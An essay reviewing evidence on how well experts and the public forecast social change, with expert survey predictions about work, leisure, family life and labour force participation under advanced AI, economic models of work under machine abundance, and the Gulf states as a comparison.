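DellaVigna and Pope put the same questions to doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and online workers. Academics predicted the scores more accurately than the undergraduates, business students and online workers, but were no better at ranking the versions of the task. The online workers' average forecast ranked the versions almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.83 for the academics. Many online workers guessed too low for every version, which made their predicted scores wrong but didn't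 affect the ranking.

Training therefore helped people judge how hard the workers would try overall, but not which incentives would work best. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics who had researched the particular kind of incentive were no more accurate than others, and neither were those with more citations, although the academics had expected their most cited colleagues to do best.

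Past accuracy was a better guide than reputation. The researchers could identify people likely to do well on some versions of the task mainly from how well they predicted others. The best fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students, chosen this way, beat the academics by 15%. Long-range forecasters would be hard to choose this way, because nobody has a long record of scored forecasts about how people's habits will change over 50 years.

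*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the results of survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. The correlation was much weaker for field experiments, which study people in ordinary life.

Newer models have since been tested on a wide range of economic experiments. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 results from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. A simple rule, predicting the average effect found in the other papers, had a median error of 0.082. The study did not ask people to forecast the same results, so it cannot show whether economists would have done better. Models learn from much of the research that economists read, so they may share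 some of the economists' mistakes.

### From an experiment to a society

Forecasting an experiment's result is easier than forecasting a society because the experiment has a comparison group. If a recession begins halfway through a trial of cash payments, it affects people in both groups, and a forecast of the difference between them may still be right. A forecast of the country's employment rate would probably be wrong, because the forecaster would have to predict the recession as well as how people respond to money.

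*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments that tested this harder kind of forecasting. In May 2020, 86 teams of researchers received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, which covered life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, support for the main parties, political polarisation, racial bias and stereotypes about women's careers. Each team chose which measures to forecast and predicted their monthly values for the following year.

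The organisers compared the research teams with 802 members of the public and with three simple rules. One rule used the historical average, another extended a straight line through past data, and the third, a random walk, started from the latest figure and added changes like those seen in the past. The teams beat all three rules on only one of the 12 measures, openly stated stereotypes about women's careers. They were clearly more accurate than the public on four measures.

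This comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, because to beat all three rules they had to beat whichever one turned out to be best, and nobody could have known in advance which that would be. They beat the rules' average performance on three measures. In the second tournament, which began that November and lasted six months, they beat all three rules on five measures and the rules' average on seven. But they did badly on political polarisation, where the straight line's error was about half as large as theirs.

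About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament these teams were no more accurate than the public. Teams that used the historical data were more accurate, and simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

Unlike DellaVigna and Vivalt, the Forecasting Collaborative found that specialist knowledge helped. Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the subject, but this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Both findings therefore suggest that choosing a specialist in the right subject makes little practical difference. Experience of earlier forecasting tournaments also helped slightly.

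The pandemic made the first tournament unusually difficult. Teams tended to stay close to the latest figures, which mostly came from before the upheaval, and their errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six. Teams that entered both tournaments reduced their error for the same six months by about a fifth once they had seen data from the pandemic. New information helped them more than earlier work on the problem, since teams that joined in November were just as accurate as those updating old forecasts.

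A year is also too short to test most forecasts about prosperity. Monthly changes in party support depend heavily on events, while changes in family size or working hours build up over decades. A specialist who cannot predict next spring's opinion polls might still understand how people's behaviour changes as they grow richer. Testing this requires forecasts made decades ago and recorded precisely enough to score.

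### Forecasts over decades

Such forecasts are rare, and even a precise one may become impossible to score. Open Philanthropy points out that the statistic a forecast refers to may no longer be reliably measured by its target date.

Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* contains one of the few long lists of forecasts that anyone has scored as a whole. Besides forecasting population and working hours, they named 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reviews a study in which Richard Albright asked eight experts in 2002 to rate each innovation forecast on a five-point scale. By their average ratings, about 45% were accurate. The most accurate included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the least accurate included human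 hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the forecasts. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. They rated some innovations on a separate list of 25 less likely ones as high as five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought those on the main list were more likely than that, and not just that most had a good chance of arriving.

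This score shows that two leading specialists could be right about many developments over three decades and still be far too confident in their list. It doesn't show whether futurists predict better than other people, because nobody asked a comparison group in 1967 to judge the same list. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were also so vague that the judges disagreed about them, and the list concerns inventions rather than behaviour.

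The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project, reported in 2005, collected forecasts of world politics and economics, mostly up to five years ahead. Experts struggled to beat people from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation when they predicted economic indicators and changes of leader or policy. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the common summary that these results showed experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

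In that paper, Tetlock and colleagues scored a smaller set of forecasts that participants had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Participants had estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, that countries' borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

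A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), measured how well forecasters distinguished cases where a change happened from those where it didn't. The score is the probability that a forecaster gave, for example, a higher chance of going nuclear to a country that did so than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. On nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.98 for five-year forecasts and 0.97 for 25-year ones, while generalists, who were well informed but worked in other areas, scored 0.93 and 0.89. On borders, specialists had no consistent advantage, and scores fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25.

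The nuclear specialists were better than the generalists at identifying countries that would get nuclear weapons and at ruling out most of those that wouldn't. On average, they gave Pakistan a 71% chance of getting them within 25 years, compared with the generalists' 51%, and Saudi Arabia a 6% chance, compared with 14%. They were wrong about Iran, which they gave a 52% chance.

This is the clearest evidence that specialists can have an advantage when forecasting decades ahead, but it rests on only three new nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. India and Pakistan both tested weapons in 1998, a year after the second round of forecasts, so much of that round's apparent skill at 25 years may have been skill at predicting the next year. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that their samples were small and that participants had little time to think.

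The score measures only whether forecasters put countries in the right order. If the specialists had halved every probability they gave, their score would have been the same. Similarly, a forecaster could correctly rank countries by how far their working hours will fall and still miss the size of the fall by ten hours a week in every one.

### When specialists have an advantage

Tetlock and colleagues discuss political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation for why expertise helped more in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons than in forecasting border changes. He argued that expertise helps most when events have fairly regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain technology and strong political motives to build nuclear weapons, and a specialist can check for both. Borders change for too many different reasons for expertise to help as much. Expertise also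 adds little when causes are so regular that anyone can make the forecast.

In his own research, Treisman found that the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to forecast over long periods than short ones. A richer country may be more likely to become democratic eventually, even if nobody can predict the year its government will fall. Some other responses to prosperity may also be easier to forecast over long periods, since short-run disturbances such as recessions matter less over several decades. But a long horizon doesn't remove every disturbance. The baby boom lasted long enough to ruin forecasts made 25 years ahead.

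Treisman's reasoning implies that specialists should have little advantage in predicting that richer families will spend a smaller share of their budgets on food, because a simple rule captures such a regular pattern. They may have a larger advantage in predicting working hours, because most people wouldn't think to combine the predictable effects of pensions, labour law and women's employment. But they must also predict which laws governments will pass, which makes working hours harder to forecast.

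Specialists can also help choose between simple rules. "No change" and "the trend will continue" often give very different forecasts, and neither is always better. Extending past patterns worked well for Kreps's forecast of working hours but badly for demographers in the 1930s. A statistician can easily apply either rule, but judging whether a past pattern is likely to last requires knowing why it arose.

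Knowing the causes also lets specialists say what would change their forecasts. The political scientist Paul Poast, another commentator on Tetlock's study, argued that policymakers learn less from a single probability than from knowing what would raise or lower it. Most claims about abundance are conditional, and they are hard to score because we can observe only what happens under the conditions that occur.

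Experiments can test a few of these conditional forecasts on a small scale. In May 2026, a year-long trial offering employees extended unpaid leave began at the travel company Trip.com, and the Social Science Prediction Platform has invited forecasts about it. The researchers will measure how many employees take the leave and how it affects their productivity. Unlike the cash trials, the trial will show how much people value time off when they must give up pay for it.

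## What do experts now predict about work and family life under advanced AI?

The survey by Karger and colleagues contains the most detailed recorded forecasts of work under advanced AI. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The researchers invited 4,866 experts but recruited only 69 economists, 27 staff of AI companies and 25 specialists in AI policy. They also recruited 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The economists who answered were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers to compensate.

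Respondents read three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can complete half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, though businesses might still be slow to use it.

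The economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. They then forecast the US labour force participation rate, which was about 62% when the survey closed. The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2050. The last column gives the typical forecaster's 80% range under rapid progress.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Participation, slow | Participation, moderate | Participation, rapid | 80% range, rapid |
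|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 45.5–61.0% |
| AI company and policy experts | 16.1% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% | 45.7–61.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% | 46.8–63.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 58.0% | 53.3–62.5% |

The annual participation rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. A fall to 55% would be historically large, but far smaller than the fall implied by the 1966 estimate that only a tenth of Americans would be working by 2000. The economists are also very unsure, with a typical range from almost no change to a labour force about a quarter smaller relative to the population.

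Few of the economists expect mass unemployment. Their median forecast for the unemployment rate in 2050 is 5% overall and 6% under rapid progress, while the AI experts' median under rapid progress is 8%. If the economists' medians for participation and unemployment both proved right, about 52% of adults would have jobs, compared with 60% at the start of 2025. The economists expect many of those jobs to be in care and other services, whose share of the labour force would rise from 46% to 57%.

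### Choice, lost jobs and ageing

The labour force participation rate falls when people retire early because their shares have risen sharply, when jobseekers give up after repeated rejections, and when the population ages. The 55% forecast combines all three, and only the first is a behavioural response to abundance.

The economists expect labour force participation to fall 2.8 percentage points by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 7 points if it is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. At today's population that is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million "lost jobs", but some of those people might leave work because they can afford to.

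Even the 2.8 points are hard to interpret. Karger and colleagues note in a summary of the survey that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises the US Congress, projects a rate of about 62.2% for 2050. That is three points above the economists' forecast even for slow AI progress. The economists may expect ageing to have a larger effect than the CBO does, or they may think that even modest AI will push people out of work. If the CBO is right about what would happen without AI, AI would account for nearly all of the fall that the economists forecast under rapid progress.

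In the respondents' written explanations, one economist said fast progress could "make us so wealthy that people prefer leisure". Other respondents expected flexible, AI-assisted work to keep older people and women in the labour force. But economists emphasised discouraged workers, who stop looking for work because AI has made their skills obsolete, more than the other groups did.

The economists' income forecasts also give little reason to expect a large increase in chosen leisure. Under rapid progress, the economists expect median household income, after inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, a gain of 24%, which is far short of radical abundance. If people responded to income as British men did between 1931 and 2011, that gain would cut working hours by about 4%. They expect labour force participation to fall by 11% of its current level. The comparison is rough, because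 participation doesn't measure how long people work, but it suggests that most of the expected fall comes from something other than typical families growing richer.

One question that came closer to a forecast of behaviour was what would happen if the government paid every adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% tax on goods and services. The median economist expected this to lower labour force participation in 2030 by two percentage points, whether or not AI progress was rapid. In the OpenResearch trial, the same payment reduced the share of recipients with a job by about four percentage points.

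The two figures may be consistent. A universal payment would also go to pensioners, who have no job to leave. Trial recipients who stopped work but looked for another job still counted as part of the labour force. But a lasting payment, and a tax that lowers what an hour's pay will buy, could each reduce work more than the trial did.

The economists also predicted that guaranteeing everyone a job at $15 an hour or more would raise labour force participation by one or two percentage points. People who had left work because they preferred leisure would be unlikely to come back for that wage, so the economists seem to think that a few million people outside the labour force would rather be in it.

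### Why the forecasters disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. The split relies on a standard identity:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Y is the participation rate in 2050, and S is the AI scenario, either rapid or not. The first term is the average spread that would remain if everyone knew which scenario had occurred. The second is the spread due to the expected rate differing between scenarios. The researchers then divided each term into individual forecasters' uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters.

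In the economists' forecasts of participation in 2050, 57% of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario. Another 40% comes from disagreement between economists about what would happen within the same scenario. Only 0.2% comes from disagreement about which scenario will occur.

Suppose two economists both expect labour force participation of 55% under rapid AI progress and 59% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their overall forecasts are 58.6% and 57.8%, less than a point apart. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 14% chance, but one expects participation of 58% if it happens and 60% if it doesn't, while the other expects 48% and 56%. Their overall forecasts are 59.7% and 54.9%, almost five points apart.

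The scenario matters so little partly because the economists think rapid progress would change participation by only a few percentage points. With a gap of four points and a 14% chance of rapid progress, the scenario accounts for about 1.9 of the total variance of 45. Raising the chance to 50% would increase that contribution only to 4.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have understood the same label differently. Many seem to have pictured AI that was better at thinking but worse at physical work than the scenario described. The researchers also had to discard 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the ranges and probabilities were inconsistent.

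The 2050 results have a larger problem, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave open the next 20 years. Two economists who both assume rapid progress by 2030 may still disagree about whether AI then stalls or keeps improving, and the method counts this as disagreement about economics. Disagreement within scenarios makes up 12% of the variance in the participation forecasts for 2030 and 40% for 2050, which is consistent with this. The finding is therefore more convincing for 2030 than for 2050.

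### How likely is rapid progress?

The economists finished answering in February 2026, and AI has since advanced faster than many experts expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. Those experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found by the company's AI of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

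AI progress in software has also outpaced forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey from April and May that asked how long the software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would get, measured by the time they take a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. The testing organisation METR had already measured three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

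In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of tasks AI completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. If the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew at the same pace, it passed eight hours in about October, years before the median date experts had forecast.

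By this measure, AI could already do roughly what the slow scenario describes for software in 2030, so the economists' 39% chance of slow progress now looks too high. It is less clear how much to raise their 14% chance of rapid progress. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike many jobs that clients pay for, and neither result covers robots, which in the rapid scenario would have to work in any home or factory.

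The 14% also needs careful reading because respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best match. LEAP had used a similar question, and commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the 23% it reported for rapid progress was a forecast of panellists' judgements. The institute revised its wording in response.

Doubling the economists' probability of rapid progress to 28% would lower their expected labour force participation rate for 2050 by only about half a point. LEAP members who answered the same questions in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than Karger's respondents had, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts. The computer scientists on the panel were an exception, and their median forecast for participation in 2050 under rapid progress was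 50%. A quarter of them expected 30% or less.

### What technology leaders expect

The heads of technology companies have made bolder predictions. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could push US unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The typical economist in the survey gave only a one-in-ten chance that unemployment would exceed 7.8% in 2030, or 9.9% if AI progress was rapid, so most of them thought even 10% was unlikely. Amodei said only that unemployment could rise that high and gave no probability, so a rate of 6% in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong.

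Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while the world grew much richer. That October Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that AI "will eliminate jobs". Neither quotation includes a forecast of how many jobs would go or whether people would find others, so both statements would be true if AI replaced every typist and all the typists became nurses.

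Elon Musk told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. This is mainly a claim about what people could afford, since work is already optional for anyone with enough savings. Musk did not say what share of people would stop working.

In his best-known forecast, Dimon told Bloomberg in October 2023 that the next generation would probably work three and a half days a week, which is 30% less than five. In long-run data, people have worked about 0.15% to 0.2% less for each 1% rise in output per hour. At that rate, output per hour would have to rise six- to elevenfold before people worked 30% less. The economists expect productivity to be growing by 4% a year in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. At that pace, the working week would take roughly 45 to 60 years to shorten as much as Dimon predicted, so today's children might see it late in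 their careers. At the 2% a year the economists expect if AI progresses slowly, it would take about twice as long.

Some people in the industry expect the opposite. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Fox Business in August 2025 that AI would probably make people busier because they would have more ideas to pursue. The economists' forecasts are closer to his view than to Musk's. When they explained their participation forecasts, one of the most common themes was that workers would retrain and move to other jobs.

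### Are AI users working less?

The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that about a third of recent users said AI helped them finish tasks one to two hours faster. Of workers who said they used AI in their jobs, 24% had used it every day in the previous week and 30% had not used it at all.

The time that AI saves on a task does not necessarily become time off. Hamilton, in *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time*, cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI saves its users 5.4% of their working time, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Hamilton also describes a University of California, Berkeley study that followed 200 workers at an American technology company for eight months. The workers took on a wider range of tasks and did more of them at once, and their work became more demanding. The company may be unusual,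 but the study shows how an employer or a keen worker can fill the time that AI saves with more work.

Time diaries suggest the same. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) analysed one-day diaries from 124,385 Americans outside the technology sector, collected between 2004 and 2023. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, weekly work in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 hours relative to one at the 25th. Over the whole period, workers in the more exposed occupation worked 2.25 hours more a week. The difference was about half as large when the researchers looked at changes within the same occupation.

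The extra work came mostly at the expense of relaxing, socialising and travelling. Leisure at a screen held up better.

Jiang and colleagues offer three explanations. Where AI makes an hour's work more productive, hourly pay tends to be higher, which encourages people to work longer. AI also helps employers monitor their staff. When offices closed in 2020, hours rose most in jobs that people could do from home and that were highly exposed to monitoring software. Finally, hours rose more where workers had few other employers to choose from, or where firms faced strong competition and passed the gains on to customers. Those workers didn't become much richer, so they had little added reason to want more time off.

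The rise of 3.75 hours a week after ChatGPT is probably too large for AI alone to explain. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that even a year later, in 2024, generative AI assisted with only 3.35% of American working hours, or less than an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. Occupations exposed to AI are often office jobs, whose hours may have changed for other reasons as the pandemic ended. The diaries also stop in 2023, before AI could do a day's work unsupervised.

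The evidence about home life is even more limited. Blank, Schubert and Zhang studied internet browsing records in a 2026 paper summarised by UCLA Anderson Review. They found that households that adopted AI did online chores more efficiently and spent more time online. But the records left out smartphones, and the researchers warned against drawing conclusions about how people use their free time overall.

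So far there is no good evidence that AI users have used their gains to take more leisure, and some evidence that they work longer. But these workers were responding to a new tool in the same job and had not become several times richer.

### Leisure and family life

Forecasters have made few recorded predictions about working hours, leisure or family life under advanced AI. Karger and colleagues report no forecasts of weekly hours, free time or births. Elon University polled Americans in October 2023 on how AI would affect the way people spend their leisure time by 2040. About 21% expected a mostly positive effect, 25% expected a mostly negative one, and 26% weren't sure. The answers don't show whether people expected more leisure or less.

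Experts have made more precise forecasts of how people will feel. In June and July 2026, LEAP asked its members to predict the world's average life satisfaction, which was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that most groups expected it to rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, and no group's median exceeded 6.1 even under rapid progress. Some forecasters feared that AI would cause a "crisis in human purpose", much as Keynes had dreaded a general nervous breakdown. Others noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had moved the average much.

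In the same survey, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 under rapid progress, compared with 85 under slow progress. Those ten extra years could add more free time than any change in the working week. With eight hours' sleep a night, as Crafts assumes, they would contain about 58,000 waking hours. A British man who cut his 2011 working hours to Keynes's 15 a week for his whole career would have gained only about 46,000. But people who expect to live to 95 may retire later, which LEAP did not cover.

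The closest recorded forecast about family life concerns relationships in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring LEAP survey, 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, as did 67% of the public and 51% of superforecasters. Fewer couples might mean fewer children, but the experts gave no figure for either.

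Writers who discuss births tend to predict only whether they will rise or fall. Caixin's *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (2026), a commentary, argues that AI will speed the decline in births, partly by giving people more entertainment. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates* bases a similar argument on smartphones, and notes that the Amish groups with the most children are those that avoid phones completely. This is weak evidence that phones reduce births, since those groups probably differ in many other ways, including how strictly they follow their religion.

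Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, is more careful and makes no overall prediction. AI could raise some women's pay, which would make children easier to afford but increase the earnings lost during time away from work. It could make fertility treatment more successful, though perhaps mainly for people who can already pay for it. Dating apps might help highly educated women find partners who share their views, while people with less education or insecure jobs struggle to find anyone. If AI lengthens the working day, as Jiang and colleagues found, couples may put off having children.

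The only figures Adserà cites for life at home come from a 2023 study of domestic work. Lehdonvirta and co-authors asked 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain how far machines could take over 17 domestic tasks within ten years. On average, the researchers estimated that machines could save 39% of the time spent on these tasks, with 44% for housework such as cleaning and only 28% for looking after people. Like the engineers' estimates of the 1930s, these figures cover what machines could do, not whether parents would trust a robot with a baby or how they would use the time saved.

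The economist Scott Sumner thinks AI has made it "almost impossible to forecast" beyond a certain point. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, he says he is instinctively sceptical of panics about birth rates but can find no logical reason why the pessimists are wrong.

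## How far does the past record apply to abundance produced by AI?

Every estimate of how working hours respond to income comes from a world in which production needed human labour. Output and wages rose together, so most people grew richer because each hour of work earned more. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) point out that people who are confident jobs will remain plentiful are extrapolating from the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution, the same period that the estimates of working hours come from.

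AI might break the link between output and wages and leave the gains with a few owners. It might make people rich within years instead of generations and raise incomes far above any on record. It might also change what people do with free time and what it costs them to raise children.

### When income comes from machines

Korinek and Juelfs describe how wages could fall while output rises. In their scenario, machines first reduce the demand for some kinds of work and later can do every kind. Eventually a machine that replaces a worker costs less than the worker needs to survive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes technology leaders who expect something similar. Sam Altman has written that "the price of labor will fall toward zero". Dario Amodei thinks people will stay useful for a while by focusing on what they do relatively well, but not in the long run.

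Wages might hold up even if AI takes over almost every task. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models labour income as shrinking when fewer tasks need people and growing when better tools and more capital make the remaining work more valuable. If the first effect took away 5% a year and the second added 7%, labour income would still grow by about 2%. The effect of adding artificial workers depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms shift from one kind of labour to the other when their relative cost changes by 1%. If capital earns a third of all income, more artificial workers eventually raise human pay when this elasticity is below three and lower it when it is above three.

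Suppose wages do fall, and people live mainly on dividends or government payments. Korinek and Juelfs model a worker whose satisfaction is

u(c − c<sub>0</sub>) + v(1 − l), where c = w × l + T

Here c is her consumption, c<sub>0</sub> the least she needs to survive, and l the share of her time that she works. She would produce w if she worked all the time, and she receives T from other sources. Once T covers her basic needs, she stops working altogether if w is no higher than

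v′(1) / u′(T − c<sub>0</sub>)

The top of this fraction is what she gives up by working her first hour, and the bottom is what one more pound is worth to her when she lives on T alone. As T rises, an extra pound is worth less to her, so she needs a higher wage to start working. More unearned income always reduces her hours, but a higher wage could raise or lower them.

In Fukui's simpler model, the first minutes of work are almost no burden, so a person always does some. Korinek and Juelfs think even the first hour is a real sacrifice, because it takes time she could have enjoyed. The difference hardly matters at today's incomes but could matter a great deal under abundance. A forecaster who applies a constant elasticity will never predict that people stop working, however rich they become.

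Fukui's model predicts that people would work far less if their extra income came from payments rather than higher wages. Between 1931 and 2011, British men behaved as if σ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, were about 1.4. A worker with those preferences and a 40-hour week would cut it to about 26 hours if higher wages raised her income tenfold. If payments raised her income tenfold and her wage stayed the same, she would work less than two hours a week, because an extra pound would be worth only about 4% as much to her as before and an hour's work would still earn the same number of pounds.

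In practice, people respond much less than this to unearned money. If the OpenResearch participants had those preferences, they would have cut their hours by about a fifth when the payments raised their household income by 40%, but they cut them by only 4%. They knew the payments would end after three years, which explains part of the gap. But lottery winners keep their money, and most of them also keep working. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people who don't work or don't need to, reports that 85% to 89% of winners in American and Swedish studies stayed in work. In one American study, those who stayed had won an average of $5.2 million. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or shortened their hours.

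Chan and colleagues conclude that jobs give people more than pay, including status, purpose and a structure for the day. Korinek and Juelfs also allow for these benefits, and find that someone who enjoys her job enough should keep it even if her wage falls to zero. But lottery winners stayed in jobs where other people needed them, as patients still need a nurse who wins the lottery. If a machine outperforms a nurse, she may lose the purpose and status of her job along with the wage.

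Some customers may insist that a human do the work. Korinek and Juelfs call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Such jobs will last only if people can tell humans from machines, still prefer humans when machines do the work better, and have enough income to pay for human work.

Korinek and Juelfs also ask who should stop working first. A planner maximising total wellbeing would start with the least productive workers, because their work adds least to output and they enjoy free time as much as anyone. This is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Without payments, low-paid workers might be the last to stop, because they can least afford to.

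Who owns the machines could matter as much as what they produce. If the wage of the worker in the example halved and she received no payments, she would want to work about 45 hours a week. The same technology could therefore lead one person to do almost no work and another to work more than she does now, if she could find the extra work.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explains that ownership becomes decisive once production no longer needs human thinking. As long as production still needs it, AI may increase inequality for a time, but inequality eventually falls back towards its earlier level. After that point, physical capital becomes the scarce input, and people who own none may gain little. Average income could then rise tenfold without making a typical family any richer.

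Becker's theory of family size implies that payments should encourage births more than wages do. If schooling no longer led to better-paid jobs, parents might also spend less on each child, which would make another child cheaper. Or they might compete just as hard to give their children whatever else conferred status. The lottery studies suggest that the money alone would have a modest effect. People who lost their wages and received no payments would probably have fewer children, or have them later, as couples did in the Depression.

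### Speed, scale and new uses of time

At 2% growth a year, income per person takes about 116 years to rise tenfold. At 20% a year it would take less than 13 years, so the whole rise could happen before someone starting work today reaches mid-career. Anthony Aguirre, quoted in the same collection as Altman and Amodei, warns of job losses "on a timescale far too short for society to adjust".

Working hours have so far fallen along with slow changes in labour law, pensions and unions. If incomes rose much faster than these could change, many people might keep working full weeks for years after they could afford to work less. Fast job losses would reduce hours at once, whether or not people wanted more free time.

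Attitudes to work could also make the response slow at first and then sudden. Chan and colleagues describe a German study of unemployed people who became more satisfied with their lives on reaching retirement age, when nobody expected them to have a job any more, although their income and daily routine had hardly changed. A British study found that unemployment hurt people less when their partners, or others of the same sex in their region, were also out of work. If the first people to stop working face disapproval and later ones don't, a forecaster who extrapolates from the first few years will predict too little change.

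Rapid upheaval would probably make couples delay having children, and forecasters could mistake the delay for a permanent fall in birth rates, as demographers did in the 1930s.

Worldwide output per hour grew 24-fold between 1800 and 2025, so a tenfold rise has precedent, but that growth started from poverty. A tenfold rise today would take the median American household from about $80,000 a year to $800,000, and no country has ever had a typical income near that level. People might tire of buying things and cut their hours faster than before, or they might keep working to pay for something new, such as longer lives. Even the direction of change in births is uncertain, because the apparent link between development and family size among rich countries reversed between 2005 and 2023.

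AI could also change free time and family life. Better entertainment would make time off more attractive, as cheaper recreation seems to have done in the past, and so shorten the working week. Artificial companions might reduce births by leaving fewer people looking for partners, or they might give shy people the confidence to find a partner. Robots that looked after small children would reduce the time and earnings that parents give up, which should encourage larger families. These are guesses, because hardly anyone has lived with such products. But families in the Gulf have had cheap human help at home for decades, and their experience gives some indication of how easier childcare affects family size.

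### The Gulf states

Citizens of the Gulf's oil states come closer than almost anyone to living on work that others do, because oil and gas provide much of their income and foreigners do many of the jobs that machines might do elsewhere. In Qatar in 2024, 97.4% of foreign men were in the labour force, compared with 66.0% of Qatari men and 44.1% of Qatari women, according to official figures in GLMM's *GCC*. If Qatari men and women are about equally numerous, 55% of Qatari adults were in the labour force. The economists surveyed in 2025–26 gave the same figure as their median forecast for Americans in 2050 under rapid AI progress.

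Winckler, in *The consequences of the GCC rentier nature on the labor markets*, lists extremely low labour force participation among the ways oil income distorts the region's economies. Yet the participation rate of Qatari men is only slightly below the American male rate of about 68%. The gap would be wider between men of the same age, because Qatar's citizens are younger on average, but most Qatari men still work after half a century of oil wealth.

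Gulf governments share out oil income largely by employing citizens, who may not do much work in those jobs. bpb's *Structural unemployment* describes the posts as well-paid jobs for life in which pay doesn't depend on effort. Dawn's *Putting the Gulf to work*, a news report from around 2010, found that the hours were short and the work "sometimes nonexistent". Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their national workforce, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%.

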